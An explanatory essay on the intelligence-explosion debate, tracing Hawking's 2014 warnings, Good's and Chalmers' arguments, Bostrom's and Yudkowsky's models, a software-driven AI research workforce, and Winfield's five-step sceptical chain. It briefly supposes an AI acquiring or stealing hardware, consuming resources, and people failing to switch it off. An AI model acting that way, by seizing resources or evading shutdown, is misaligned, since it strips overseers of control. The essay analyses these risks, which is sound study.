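# Is an intelligence explosion likely? The 2014 debate over Stephen Hawking's warnings and what followed

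## Hawking's 2014 warnings and what "intelligence explosion" means

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI itself, that fits years of advances into months or less. People build a machine that is good at designing machines, it helps design a better one, and the better one helps design its own successor. The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, and for decades it mostly interested computer scientists, philosophers and science fiction writers. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking brought it to a much larger public when he warned that a machine able to redesign itself could surpass humans and perhaps cause their extinction. Critics answered that too many doubtful things would have to happen first.

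The disagreement is livelier now than in 2014. AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twenty-two researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies. Whether AI progress would run away is a separate question from whether the result would be a disaster. People on both sides have often argued about one while meaning the other, and the vocabulary has added to the confusion.

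### What Hawking said

Hawking wrote his first warning with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The Independent published it on 1 May 2014, on the occasion of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about machine intelligence. The four argued that it would be a mistake to dismiss such machines as science fiction. They wrote that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than those in a human brain. They therefore thought an "explosive transition" was possible, because machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design, as Good had seen.

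If the point about physics is right, intelligence above the human level is possible, but it doesn't follow that anyone or anything would reach it quickly. The four authors gave no date and no probability. They also emphasized the benefits, writing that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might help end war, disease and poverty. But they complained that the risks were being neglected. Humanity would presumably prepare if aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, yet the four saw little serious research on how to avoid the risks of AI outside a handful of non-profit institutes.

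Hawking's second warning was shorter and much more famous. On 2 December 2014, a BBC reporter interviewed him and asked about his new communication system. Intel had developed it with help from the British company Swiftkey, whose software learned how he thought and suggested the words he might want next. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he called such primitive forms of AI very useful, but said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would take off "on its own" and "re-design itself at an ever ...", while humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

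The hedging changed between May and December. In the newspaper article, a runaway process *could* happen. In the interview, it *would* happen once full AI existed, though human extinction is still only a possibility. Hawking is more careful in the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, where he says AI might become dangerous before very long *if* it learned to design its own improvements.

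Nothing that AI could do in 2014 came near that condition, and none of the systems described here did research on AI. The Independent article listed recent landmarks: self-driving cars, a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the digital assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. City AM's *Stephen Hawking* noted that in June a program had passed a version of the Turing test by fooling 30 per cent of human judges into thinking it was a person. *Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014), a news agency report on the stir Hawking had caused, described chess programs that beat people and four-footed robots that kept their balance while a human directed them. Robots did badly in noisy and cluttered places, and they lacked common sense.

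Others shared Hawking's concern. In July 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. According to *Machine Smart*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, the book concluded that we had better be very careful about what kind of intelligent machines we build. Bostrom told Ingham and Mollard that the threat was not immediate but that machines would eventually surpass biological intelligence. The entrepreneur Elon Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat". Other experts thought the warning was overblown or that full AI was many decades away.

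### What the warning runs together

Hawking's answer to the BBC was a few sentences long and contained at least five claims. It helps to take his phrases one at a time, because each corresponds to a term that researchers now try to distinguish from the others.

"Re-design itself" describes *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps design better AI, which then helps design the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term very broadly. He applies it whether humans still do almost all the work or none of it, and whether a system edits its own files or builds an entirely new system. He also applies it whether the process explodes, multiplies the speed of progress by a fixed amount, or produces gains that soon fizzle out. In this sense, recursive self-improvement has already happened in small ways. Ord's examples include AI that found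 better methods for training neural networks in 2016, AI that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022, and AI that now helps write the code of new AI systems.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some people apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly every technology since the dawn of humanity. Others reserve it for technology that has fully automated its own improvement. When a company announces that recursive self-improvement has begun and an expert denies it, they may agree on all the facts and differ only over the definition.

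The phrase "on its own" suggests that humans no longer do the work. *AI R&D automation* means that AI systems do the research and engineering that improve AI, and the automation is full when they do all of it. Cunningham and colleagues call research *automatable* when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at an equal cost. A system that matches a good researcher but costs a hundred times as much to run does not meet this definition. Research may also be automatable while people still do it, because companies are slow to change or because a regulator requires human researchers.

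The phrase "at an ever increasing rate" is ambiguous because it fits two different processes. Suppose that the quality of AI software doubles every year. After ten years it is about a thousand times better, and each year brings a larger absolute gain than the year before, so in one sense the rate is always increasing. But the percentage growth is the same every year. This is ordinary exponential growth, and it can go on for decades without amounting to an explosion. In the second process, each doubling takes less time than the one before: twelve months, then nine, then seven.

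Only this second process is an acceleration in the sense relevant to the debate, and even then its cause matters. AI companies have for years rapidly added researchers and computer chips. If progress speeds up because they add still more, the cause lies outside the loop. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. Formally, let *A* be the level of the technology and d*A*/d*t* the speed at which it rises, so that the growth rate is (d*A*/d*t*)/*A*. Cunningham and colleagues say that acceleration is self-sustaining when, with outside inputs held fixed, the growth rate is higher at a higher level of *A*. This requires that a 1 per cent rise in *A* raise the speed of improvement by more than 1 per cent. If it raises the speed by exactly 1 per cent, growth stays exponential; if by less, the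 growth rate falls.

A better AI system earns more, and its owner can spend the earnings on chips, which makes it unclear whether those chips count as an outside input. The economists treat this as a separate loop that runs through the economy, and they add its strength to that of the research loop. So AI progress might pass the test once the earnings are included, even if it fails on software alone.

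The claim that humans "couldn't compete" concerns *superintelligence*, meaning a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The term describes a level of ability and doesn't imply that it would be reached at any particular speed. Engineers might reach superintelligence through a century of steady work without an explosion, and an explosion might stop before reaching it.

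Hawking warned of the end of the human race. In this debate, *catastrophe* means extinction or something of comparable weight, such as the permanent loss of human control over the future. The definitions of the other terms do not include catastrophe. Good is the clearest example. He opens *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) by stating that the survival of man depends on the *early* construction of such a machine. (Most authors date the paper to 1965, but the printed volume bears the later year.) He wanted the explosion, provided the machine was "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

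### Three meanings of "intelligence explosion"

Good, Chan and Cunningham use "intelligence explosion" to mean three different things, so a forecast about one may not hold for the others.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the result would be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of such ideas, in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, records that Good had described the process as early as 1959 and that Alan Turing had said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers. Good's sense of the term is distinctive because the process starts from a machine that already beats every human at everything intellectual and leads to machines far beyond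 that. He attached no timetable to the definition. Vernor Vinge, from whom Hawking and his three co-authors took the word "singularity" in 2014, was close to Good on this point. *The Coming Technological Singularity* treated superhuman intellect, rather than merely fast technical progress, as the essential feature.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by its speed, as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The systems that start it must be good at AI research but need not surpass anyone at poetry or law. The group focuses mainly on a *software-driven intelligence explosion*, which comes from better algorithms, data and code alone, because a company can use improved software almost at once, while better chips have to be made in factories first. This sense of the term is the most useful of the three for planning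 and the usual one today, but it is vague about how dramatic the acceleration must be. Chan and colleagues concede in a note that a precise test is tricky and leave it to future work.

Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion precisely, as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. For example, suppose the speed of improvement equals the square of the current level, d*A*/d*t* = *A*², and *A* starts at 1. The solution is *A* = 1/(1 − *t*). The level is 10 at time 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999, with each tenfold gain taking a tenth as long as the last. The level therefore grows without limit as *t* approaches 1, where the curve has no finite value.

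Nobody appears to expect this of a real machine. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in the infinity; proponents of such equations claim only that the curve might fit well for a while, until some limit the equation leaves out takes over. Chan and colleagues say real constraints rule it out, because some problems can't be solved until others are and hardware can only run so fast. An explosion in the economists' sense is a property of a model, so the interesting question is how long reality would follow the model.

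Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Ord gives the rule d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, which looks only slightly stronger than the exponential rule d*A*/d*t* = *A*. If *A* starts at 2, it reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and more than a million after three. If the unit is a year, Chan would surely call this an intelligence explosion, but it does not meet Cunningham's definition. Ord thinks this kind of growth is more likely if the process runs away at all, because each trip around the loop takes some time, and infinitely many trips fit into a finite period only if that time shrinks towards zero.

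The practical gap between the two modern senses depends on the numbers assumed. In an illustration by Chan and colleagues, AI does all AI research, nothing else holds it back, and each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the last, starting at four and a half months. After roughly 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. If the doublings continued for ever, the total time would still be only about 19 months. On paper, then, an explosion in Chan's sense comes just two months before one in Cunningham's, and anything the model leaves out has to take effect before those two months are over.

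### Cases that test the definitions

Programmers have used self-improving software of this kind for decades in the form of compilers. A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions that a processor can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language that it translates, so it can compile itself. If a new version produces faster code, compiling itself makes the compiler faster too. The gain stops after a pass or two because the compiler applies only the optimizations that programmers gave it.

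Chip-design software is a stronger case because its feedback loop has continued. Better chips run better design tools, which engineers use to design better chips. Chan and colleagues mention it as an older example of feedback. Chips have improved enormously, but Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that steady progress in semiconductors, as in agriculture, has required ever more research effort, so the improvement has not sustained itself. Both technologies contribute to their own improvement, and neither has exploded in any of the three senses, so the existence of a loop tells us very little. In Chan's view, AI might be different because of the share of the work that passes through the loop. A design tool speeds up some of an engineer's tasks, while AI systems could take over a growing share of the tasks, perhaps all of them.

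A speed-up that happens only once is harder to classify. Suppose a company replaces its researchers with AI systems that do the same work ten times as fast but never get any better at research. A year's worth of progress now takes about five weeks, and continues to. Ord would call this recursive self-improvement. Cunningham would not call it an explosion, because the growth rate jumps and then stays constant, and neither would Good, because the company began without an ultraintelligent machine. It does seem to meet Chan's main definition, since five years of progress happen in six months. But Chan and co-authors say in a note that self-sustaining acceleration is *necessary* for a software-driven explosion in their sense, which would exclude a single jump. Their definition is therefore too imprecise to rely on heavily in this case.

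The speed would more naturally climb to ten times its old value over several turns of the loop and then level off. The acceleration does sustain itself during the climb. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think them likely, since AI will be better at some parts of the work than at others. They describe two ways a spurt could end. AI may improve one part of the training process until it uses almost no resources, so that the part AI cannot improve accounts for nearly all the resources used. Or the improved part may approach a ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. A spurt could still advance AI very far before it ended, and an observer in the middle of one would find it hard to distinguish from the start of a longer acceleration.

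Runaway progress might be limited to coding and mathematics. The loop needs AI that is good at improving AI, which doesn't require skill at nursing or diplomacy. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that the acceleration would cover tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising algorithms, much of mathematics and programming in general, while broader abilities lagged behind. The economic effects would be real but, in their word, "jagged".

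Good's definition excludes such a case because the machine does not surpass people in all intellectual activities, which also means it is not a superintelligence. Chan's definition can include it, since Chan and colleagues allow that the products of an explosion might be superhuman in some fields and not in others. They expect that a long interval between narrow and general superiority would give society more time to respond. A mathematician might then say that the intelligence explosion had come, while a biologist still waiting for experiments might say that it had not. Whether this case would lead to catastrophe is also an open question, because Chan's group expects early superhuman ability in computer security, among other fields, and a narrow system can do a good deal of harm there.

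### Probabilities that depend on earlier steps

Both sides of the debate discuss what would happen *if* something else happened first, so they need *conditional probability*, the probability of a step given that all earlier steps have happened. If a company receives 100 applications for two jobs, interviews six applicants and hires two of them, an applicant about whom nothing else is known has a 2 per cent chance of getting a job. An applicant who has reached the interview has a one-in-three chance. Multiplying the 6 per cent chance of an interview by the one-in-three chance of a job given an interview gives the overall 2 per cent.

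Hawking's answer to the BBC was conditional. He described what AI would do once humans had fully developed it, so one can accept his answer and still think full AI very improbable. His critics reply with a *chain argument*, in which an outcome is judged improbable because it requires several uncertain steps. The steps' conditional probabilities are multiplied, so five steps at 50 per cent each leave about 3 per cent. The probability of each step must assume that the earlier steps have already happened. For self-sustaining acceleration, that means its probability in a world where AI already does all the research on AI, which may differ a great deal from the world in which the critic makes the estimate.

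## The argument that self-improving machines would lead to superintelligence

Hawking's answer to the BBC compressed an argument that Good had published almost fifty years earlier. Good needed only a few sentences for it, and its steps are these:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human at all intellectual work, including the design of machines.
2. It could therefore design better machines than humans can.
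3. An intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow.

Step 1 is true by definition. The move from step 2 to step 3 is doubtful, because a machine might design better machines than people do and still be unable to design one better than itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) answers this objection for machines built by humans. Such a machine is no better than the best machine humans can build. If it is a better designer than humans, it can build something better than that best machine, and therefore better than itself.

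Good's "better" machines might be only slightly better. He describes one act of design and, as Ord points out, leaves it implicit that the machines would repeat it. For this repetition to cause an explosion, each machine must design a successor that is better by enough to keep the process going. Good never states this premise, and much of the later debate is about whether it is true.

Good also wrote, in a sentence Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but this doesn't refute his argument, which concerns what would happen once such a machine existed.

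### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that an opponent would have to say which part is wrong. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He has three premises:

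1. AI will exist before long.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

It follows that AI++ will exist before too long. Chalmers qualifies every line with "absent defeaters", and he uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. All three premises could therefore be true without an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, in which years of progress fit into months. The later critique *Against the singularity hypothesis* addresses the stronger claim that the growth of machine intelligence would accelerate and bring a break in human history.

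Chalmers gives two arguments for the premise that human-level AI will exist. The first is that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, so engineers should eventually be able to emulate it closely, and a close emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers admits that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anyone to repeat. He avoids disputes about machine consciousness by measuring intelligence from behaviour alone. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

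The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an *extendible method*, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, since parents can't have cleverer babies by getting better at conception. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because once a copy behaves just like the original brain, a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning does look extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or let the system learn for longer. An opponent would have to argue that humans happen to be near the upper limit of intelligence, or that people can build machines as intelligent as themselves but none more intelligent. Chalmers finds neither very plausible, and developers' steady gains with machine learning since then show no sign of a barrier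 at the human level.

For the last step, Chalmers uses mathematical induction, a form of proof in which a claim holds for the first case and carries over from each case to the next. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its makers. If a machine significantly more intelligent than its maker can always build a successor significantly more intelligent than itself, the series continues until it reaches AI++. The step from one machine to the next relies on the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis states precisely the premise missing from Good's argument, and Chalmers regards it as the most crucial assumption in his own argument. It only has to hold for some type of system, over as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

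Whether a gain in intelligence is "proportionate" depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose four successive machines score 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, each ten times as intelligent as the last. On a logarithmic scale they score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the proportional gains shrink. Chalmers concedes that for almost any measure on which the argument works there is another on which it fails, so he asks for a measure that fits ordinary judgements of intelligence. A listener at one of his talks complained, in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper does define them, but only by comparison with people and a mouse.

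Chalmers has a better answer to this worry, which is to replace intelligence with a specific ability, such as programming. He supposes that systems with more of this ability are proportionately better at building systems with still more of it. If people can then build a machine that programs better than they do, programming ability will explode, along with any other ability that rises with it. Those other abilities might include scientific reasoning but not wisdom. Chalmers counts the possibility that only programming ability would explode among the obstacles to his conclusion.

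A *defeater* is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because, if a defeater were anything that could prevent superintelligence, his claim that superintelligence will come unless there are defeaters would be trivially true. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others involve motives. People might ban the research, or the machines might conclude that building their own replacements is not in their interest. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely to stop the process. When he discussed a ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not impose one, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first.

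### Gains that compound and gains that run out

The proportionality thesis is easiest to assess with a numerical example. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that designed it, the level of intelligence is 2.6 times the starting value after ten generations, more than a hundred times after 49, and nearly 14,000 times after 100. In this calculation, the level keeps rising without limit.

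Now suppose that the gains halve with each generation. The first machine improves on its designer by 10 per cent, the next by 5 per cent, and the next by 2.5 per cent. The level rises from 1 to 1.10, then 1.155, 1.184 and 1.199, but it never exceeds about 1.214, however many generations follow. Every machine in this series designs one better than itself, as Good imagined, but none becomes superintelligent.

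Growth without a ceiling doesn't guarantee an explosion either. If the first gain is 10 per cent and the next ones are a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on, the level eventually passes any given value. But it takes more than 600 generations to double and roughly 60 billion billion to rise a hundredfold. An explosion requires the gains to stay large, and the premise that each machine can build a better one doesn't establish that they will.

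Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles, but he expects that a 10 per cent rise in ability would lead to so many breakthroughs that the next rise would be larger. He suggests that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. The example shows that small differences between designers can have huge effects on their designs, but not that the advantage carries over to the next generation of designers, since Turing's computer did not go on to design a better one. Only evidence about AI research itself could show which series it resembles, and Chalmers had none.

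### Faster machines and more intelligent machines

Mathematical induction doesn't show how long the process would take. Forty-nine generations would take about half a century at one a year, but less than a year at one a week. Chalmers gets his "soon after" by also assuming that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain. He draws on a separate idea, the *speed explosion*, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985.

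Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers, and that AI systems running on the latest chips take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years. The AI designers then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year. The following doublings take six months, three months, six weeks, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on machine superintelligence, used the same series and forecast a singularity by 2021. He later stopped endorsing the date and the extrapolation of hardware trends behind it.

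The speed doesn't have to double with each generation. Ord reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec found that a much weaker condition is enough. If the first generation takes two years and later ones work four, nine and sixteen times as fast as the first, and so on, the limit comes after about 3.3 years. If they work only two, three and four times as fast, and so on, there is no limit point, because the total time grows without bound.

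In a speed explosion, machines do the same thinking in less time, whereas in an *intelligence* explosion they think of things their predecessors could not. Chalmers treats the two as logically independent but notes that they combine well. If every two years of design work yield a machine that is twice as fast and also 10 per cent more intelligent, the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold gain in intelligence take less than four years, instead of the 98 they would take without the increase in speed. The last forty generations would take less than three days in total. No factory could produce new chips that fast, so the model must fail well before then.

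Speed can also partly offset diminishing returns. If machines' intelligence levelled off at 21 per cent above their makers' but they ran a thousand times as fast, they would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. According to Chalmers, this would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a formula in which the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, explains optimisation power as the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance as how hard it is for that effort to make the system smarter. Bostrom used the formula to consider how long the transition from human-level machines to superintelligence might take. He called the transition slow if it took decades or centuries,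 moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes the formula as d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*, where *I* is intelligence, *O* is optimisation power and *R* is recalcitrance. When a system works on its own improvement, an increase in *I* raises *O*, which creates feedback. In the simplest case *O* equals *I*, and the growth of *I* then depends on how *R* changes. Each case in the table starts at a level of 1.

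| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Equation | Level after 10 units of time |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion | d*I*/d*t* = *I*² | Passes every finite level before time 1 |
| Stays constant | d*I*/d*t* = *I* | About 22,000 |
| Rises with the square root | d*I*/d*t* = √*I* | 36 |
| Rises in proportion | d*I*/d*t* = 1 | 11 |

Benthall, a critic of Bostrom, works through two of these cases. Constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, which he is willing to call an intelligence explosion. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, growth is merely linear and there is no explosion. By the test that each doubling must take less time than the last, even the exponential case falls short, and only falling recalcitrance passes. (Effort that grew faster than intelligence would have the same effect.)

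Benthall observes that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities. Without units the formula can't be wrong, because one can always work out afterwards a value for recalcitrance that fits what happened. The formula is still useful because it separates claims about effort from claims about difficulty, and each needs its own evidence.

Bostrom expected low difficulty partly because a machine that had just reached human level would have easy gains within reach, such as quickly reading everything on the internet or running on far more hardware. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one participant objected that developers would already have used up such gains on the way to human level. Later evidence supports this objection. Chan and colleagues note that AI progress has relied heavily on internet data, so developers took that gain long before any machine could match a good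 researcher. The participant concluded that the case for a fast transition must rest on an enormous increase in effort. Effort increases in many fields without such a jump, and the participant thought Bostrom had not shown why AI would be different.

### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

A year before Bostrom's book, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) described self-improvement as investment. An AI uses its intelligence to get faster hardware or better algorithms, which make it more intelligent, and it reinvests the added intelligence in the same way. Yudkowsky asks how large the returns on this reinvestment are and calls this an open problem.

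He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, while warning that the behaviour of uranium atoms is not evidence about minds. The key number is *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago brought *k* to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. It grew so slowly because the reaction depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that appear with a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the undelayed neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So *k* determines whether the reaction grows, but how fast it grows also depends on the *generation time*, the time it takes to go around the loop once.

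The series of 10, 5, 2.5 per cent and so on has a *k* of one half, because each gain produces another half as large. The gains add up to 10/(1 − ½), or 20 per cent, and compounding brings the total to about 21. A constant gain of 10 per cent has a *k* of 1.

Yudkowsky describes what might happen at different values of *k*. With *k* below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". In his example, returns grow only with the logarithm of effort, as in many search problems. An AI that puts in a million units of work gets back 6, and reinvesting those 6 raises the return only to 6.000003. With *k* just above 1, AI systems gradually take over more of the economy's mental work and growth speeds up over years, a view he associates with the economist Robin Hanson. An explosion needs a *k* well above 1 and a short generation time, so that the AI can reinvest its gains without waiting for new chip factories.

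Yudkowsky argues for the explosion, and his main evidence is biological. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence does not seem to have become drastically harder to produce. Humans also developed everything from farming to computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make the equivalent changes to itself. Yudkowsky calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It also ends at the human level, so it is at best indirect evidence about how hard the next steps would be.

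### A workforce instead of a self-rewriting machine

In Yudkowsky's scenario a single AI rewrites its own software, buys or steals more hardware, and soon designs its own molecular factories. The software-driven intelligence explosion, now the most discussed version of the argument, does without such a machine. Chan and colleagues describe its mechanism in two parts:

1. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research and development, they enlarge the effective research workforce.
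2. This workforce produces still better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce further.

"Effective" means that the workforce is measured by the number of human researchers who could do the same work. Chan's group estimate its size from OpenAI's computing power, which they think could generate about ten trillion tokens a day. (Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write.) On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. The group say their estimate could be ten times too high or too low. The calculation assumes that a system as good as a top researcher would need about as much computing power to run as today's weaker ones, which nobody can yet check.

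The feedback loop works because better software enlarges the AI workforce without any new chips. If a company can run the same AI system with half the computing power, it can run twice as many copies. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If better software accounted for all of this decline, the workforce would grow a hundredfold in between eight months and a little over two years. Better hardware accounts for some of the decline, so the growth would take longer. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

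In this argument, AI systems work much as a company's human researchers do. They write code, run experiments and train the next model, which then replaces them, so no machine has to edit itself. Chalmers mentions in a footnote that Solomonoff had already considered a "population explosion" of artificial AI researchers.

The change makes several of the older premises unnecessary. The process no longer requires Good's ultraintelligent machine, only AI systems that are competent researchers and cheap enough to run in large numbers. It can also begin gradually, before AI does all of the research. Chalmers saw the greatest risk of failure in whether the machines would want successors, but this no longer matters because companies want better AI and can assign the work.

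The argument still needs the premise missing from Good's, now applied to a workforce. When the number of AI researchers doubles, the next doubling comes sooner only if their extra work more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and if shortages of computing power, data or time don't hold them up. To show how large the speed-up could be, Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if there were a tenth as many human researchers as today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. Progress would probably slow dramatically, but it doesn't follow that ten times as many researchers would make it ten times faster. The comparison makes it plausible that researchers matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how much each additional one would add.

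Even if the AI workforce grows explosively, it may not become superintelligent. Ord uses the term "labour explosion" for models in which AI systems only become cheaper to run, because the result is vastly more researchers of the same quality. He sees this as something of a lower bound, since the researchers could also try to make their successors more intelligent and would presumably do so when that was worthwhile. But he adds that there is still no model of this second process, which is the one Good had in mind.

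## The 2014 reply that the danger needs too many unlikely steps

The case for an intelligence explosion starts from machines that can already do research on AI. In 2014 the British roboticist Alan Winfield replied in two Guardian columns that a good deal would have to happen before such machines existed, and a good deal more before they harmed anyone. In the first, *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein’s monster*, Winfield (2014) argued that "doomsayers" were wrong to believe that ever cleverer machines, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films, would overwhelm humanity. Hauert (2014), a colleague at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, shared the column with the summary that people need to be cautious but can keep control. The second column, *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (Winfield, 2014), followed in September.

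Both columns came out after Hawking's newspaper article of May 2014 and before his BBC interview in December, which included the famous sentence about the end of the human race. Winfield was therefore answering an idea already in the news.

### Five ifs

Winfield lists the steps in a chapter of 2019, *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence, the singularity and simulationism*. Since the chapter repeats part of the September column almost word for word, the list may well go back to 2014 too. For the risk to become real, he argues, all of these things have to happen:

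1. People build an AI equivalent to a human.
2. That AI comes to understand fully how it works.
3. It succeeds in improving itself until it is superintelligent.
4. The superintelligent AI starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

If they all happen, he says, "we may well have a problem". But he judges that the risk, "while not impossible, is improbable".

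This is a chain argument, and its arithmetic is short. Writing P(2 | 1) for the probability of step 2 given that step 1 has happened, the probability of the whole chain is

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4).

Winfield gives no numbers. The table shows how the product shrinks if the conditional probability of every link is 80 per cent, and if it is 50 per cent.

| The chain holds as far as | 80% per link | 50% per link |
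|---|---|---|
| Human-equivalent AI | 80% | 50% |
| Full self-understanding | 64% | 25% |
| Superintelligence | 51% | 13% |
| Harmful use of resources | 41% | 6% |
| Failure to switch it off | 33% | 3% |

For the total to fall below 10 per cent, the links have to be below about 63 per cent each, so having five steps doesn't make an outcome improbable unless there is also real doubt about the steps. (Critics of such chains add that people tend to rate the later links too low.)

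But one unlikely step is enough to make the danger unlikely. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page used by people who study catastrophic risks, calls a model *conjunctive* if the disaster requires several conditions together. In such a model, the disaster can't be more probable than its least probable condition. A sceptic who is certain of the first four steps but sees only a 2 per cent chance that people would fail to switch the machine off can put the danger no higher than 2 per cent.

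The last two links concern what a superintelligent machine does and whether people can stop it, not whether an intelligence explosion happens. If each link has an 80 per cent chance, superintelligence is slightly more likely than not, while catastrophe has a probability of one in three. Someone could therefore consistently believe that an explosion will probably happen and that disaster probably won't.

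Even the first three links don't quite describe an explosion, because none of them mentions speed. A machine that needed a century to improve itself to superintelligence would satisfy all three. Winfield says elsewhere in the chapter that the idea of the singularity involves a machine that *rapidly* reinvents itself, but he doesn't make this a separate link. An explosion in the sense of Chan and colleagues would need a link about speed, but its first link could be weaker than Winfield's, since the AI would only have to be good at AI research.

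### Winfield's case against the links

Winfield's longest argument is against the first link. He says human intelligence consists of several abilities, including working out what other people believe and intend, and develops in a body through years of growth and upbringing. Faster computers won't produce this by themselves, he argues, just as 150,000 tons of marble won't produce a cathedral without a design and people who know how to build it. He was confident that robots would not be smarter than humans by 2049, although he cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI during the 2040s. In 2017, euRobotics, a European robotics association, reported his view that it could take hundreds of years.

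Winfield also estimated how much energy it would take to evolve intelligence in simulation, which would avoid the problem of understanding it. A programmer would simulate a population of creatures, test them, breed from the best and repeat. The energy needed is *E* = *gpe*, where *g* is the number of generations, *p* the size of the population and *e* the energy to simulate and test one creature. Winfield put *e* at about 0.1 exajoules for a creature with a brain as complex as a human's (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). He multiplied this by a million to allow for the generations, the individuals, the other species that would have to evolve alongside, and the failed attempts, which gave 100,000 exajoules. Humanity used about 539 exajoules in 2010, so the project would use all the world's energy for roughly 200 years. The estimate comes from a 2014 conference paper that he also described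 on Robohub, a website about robotics.

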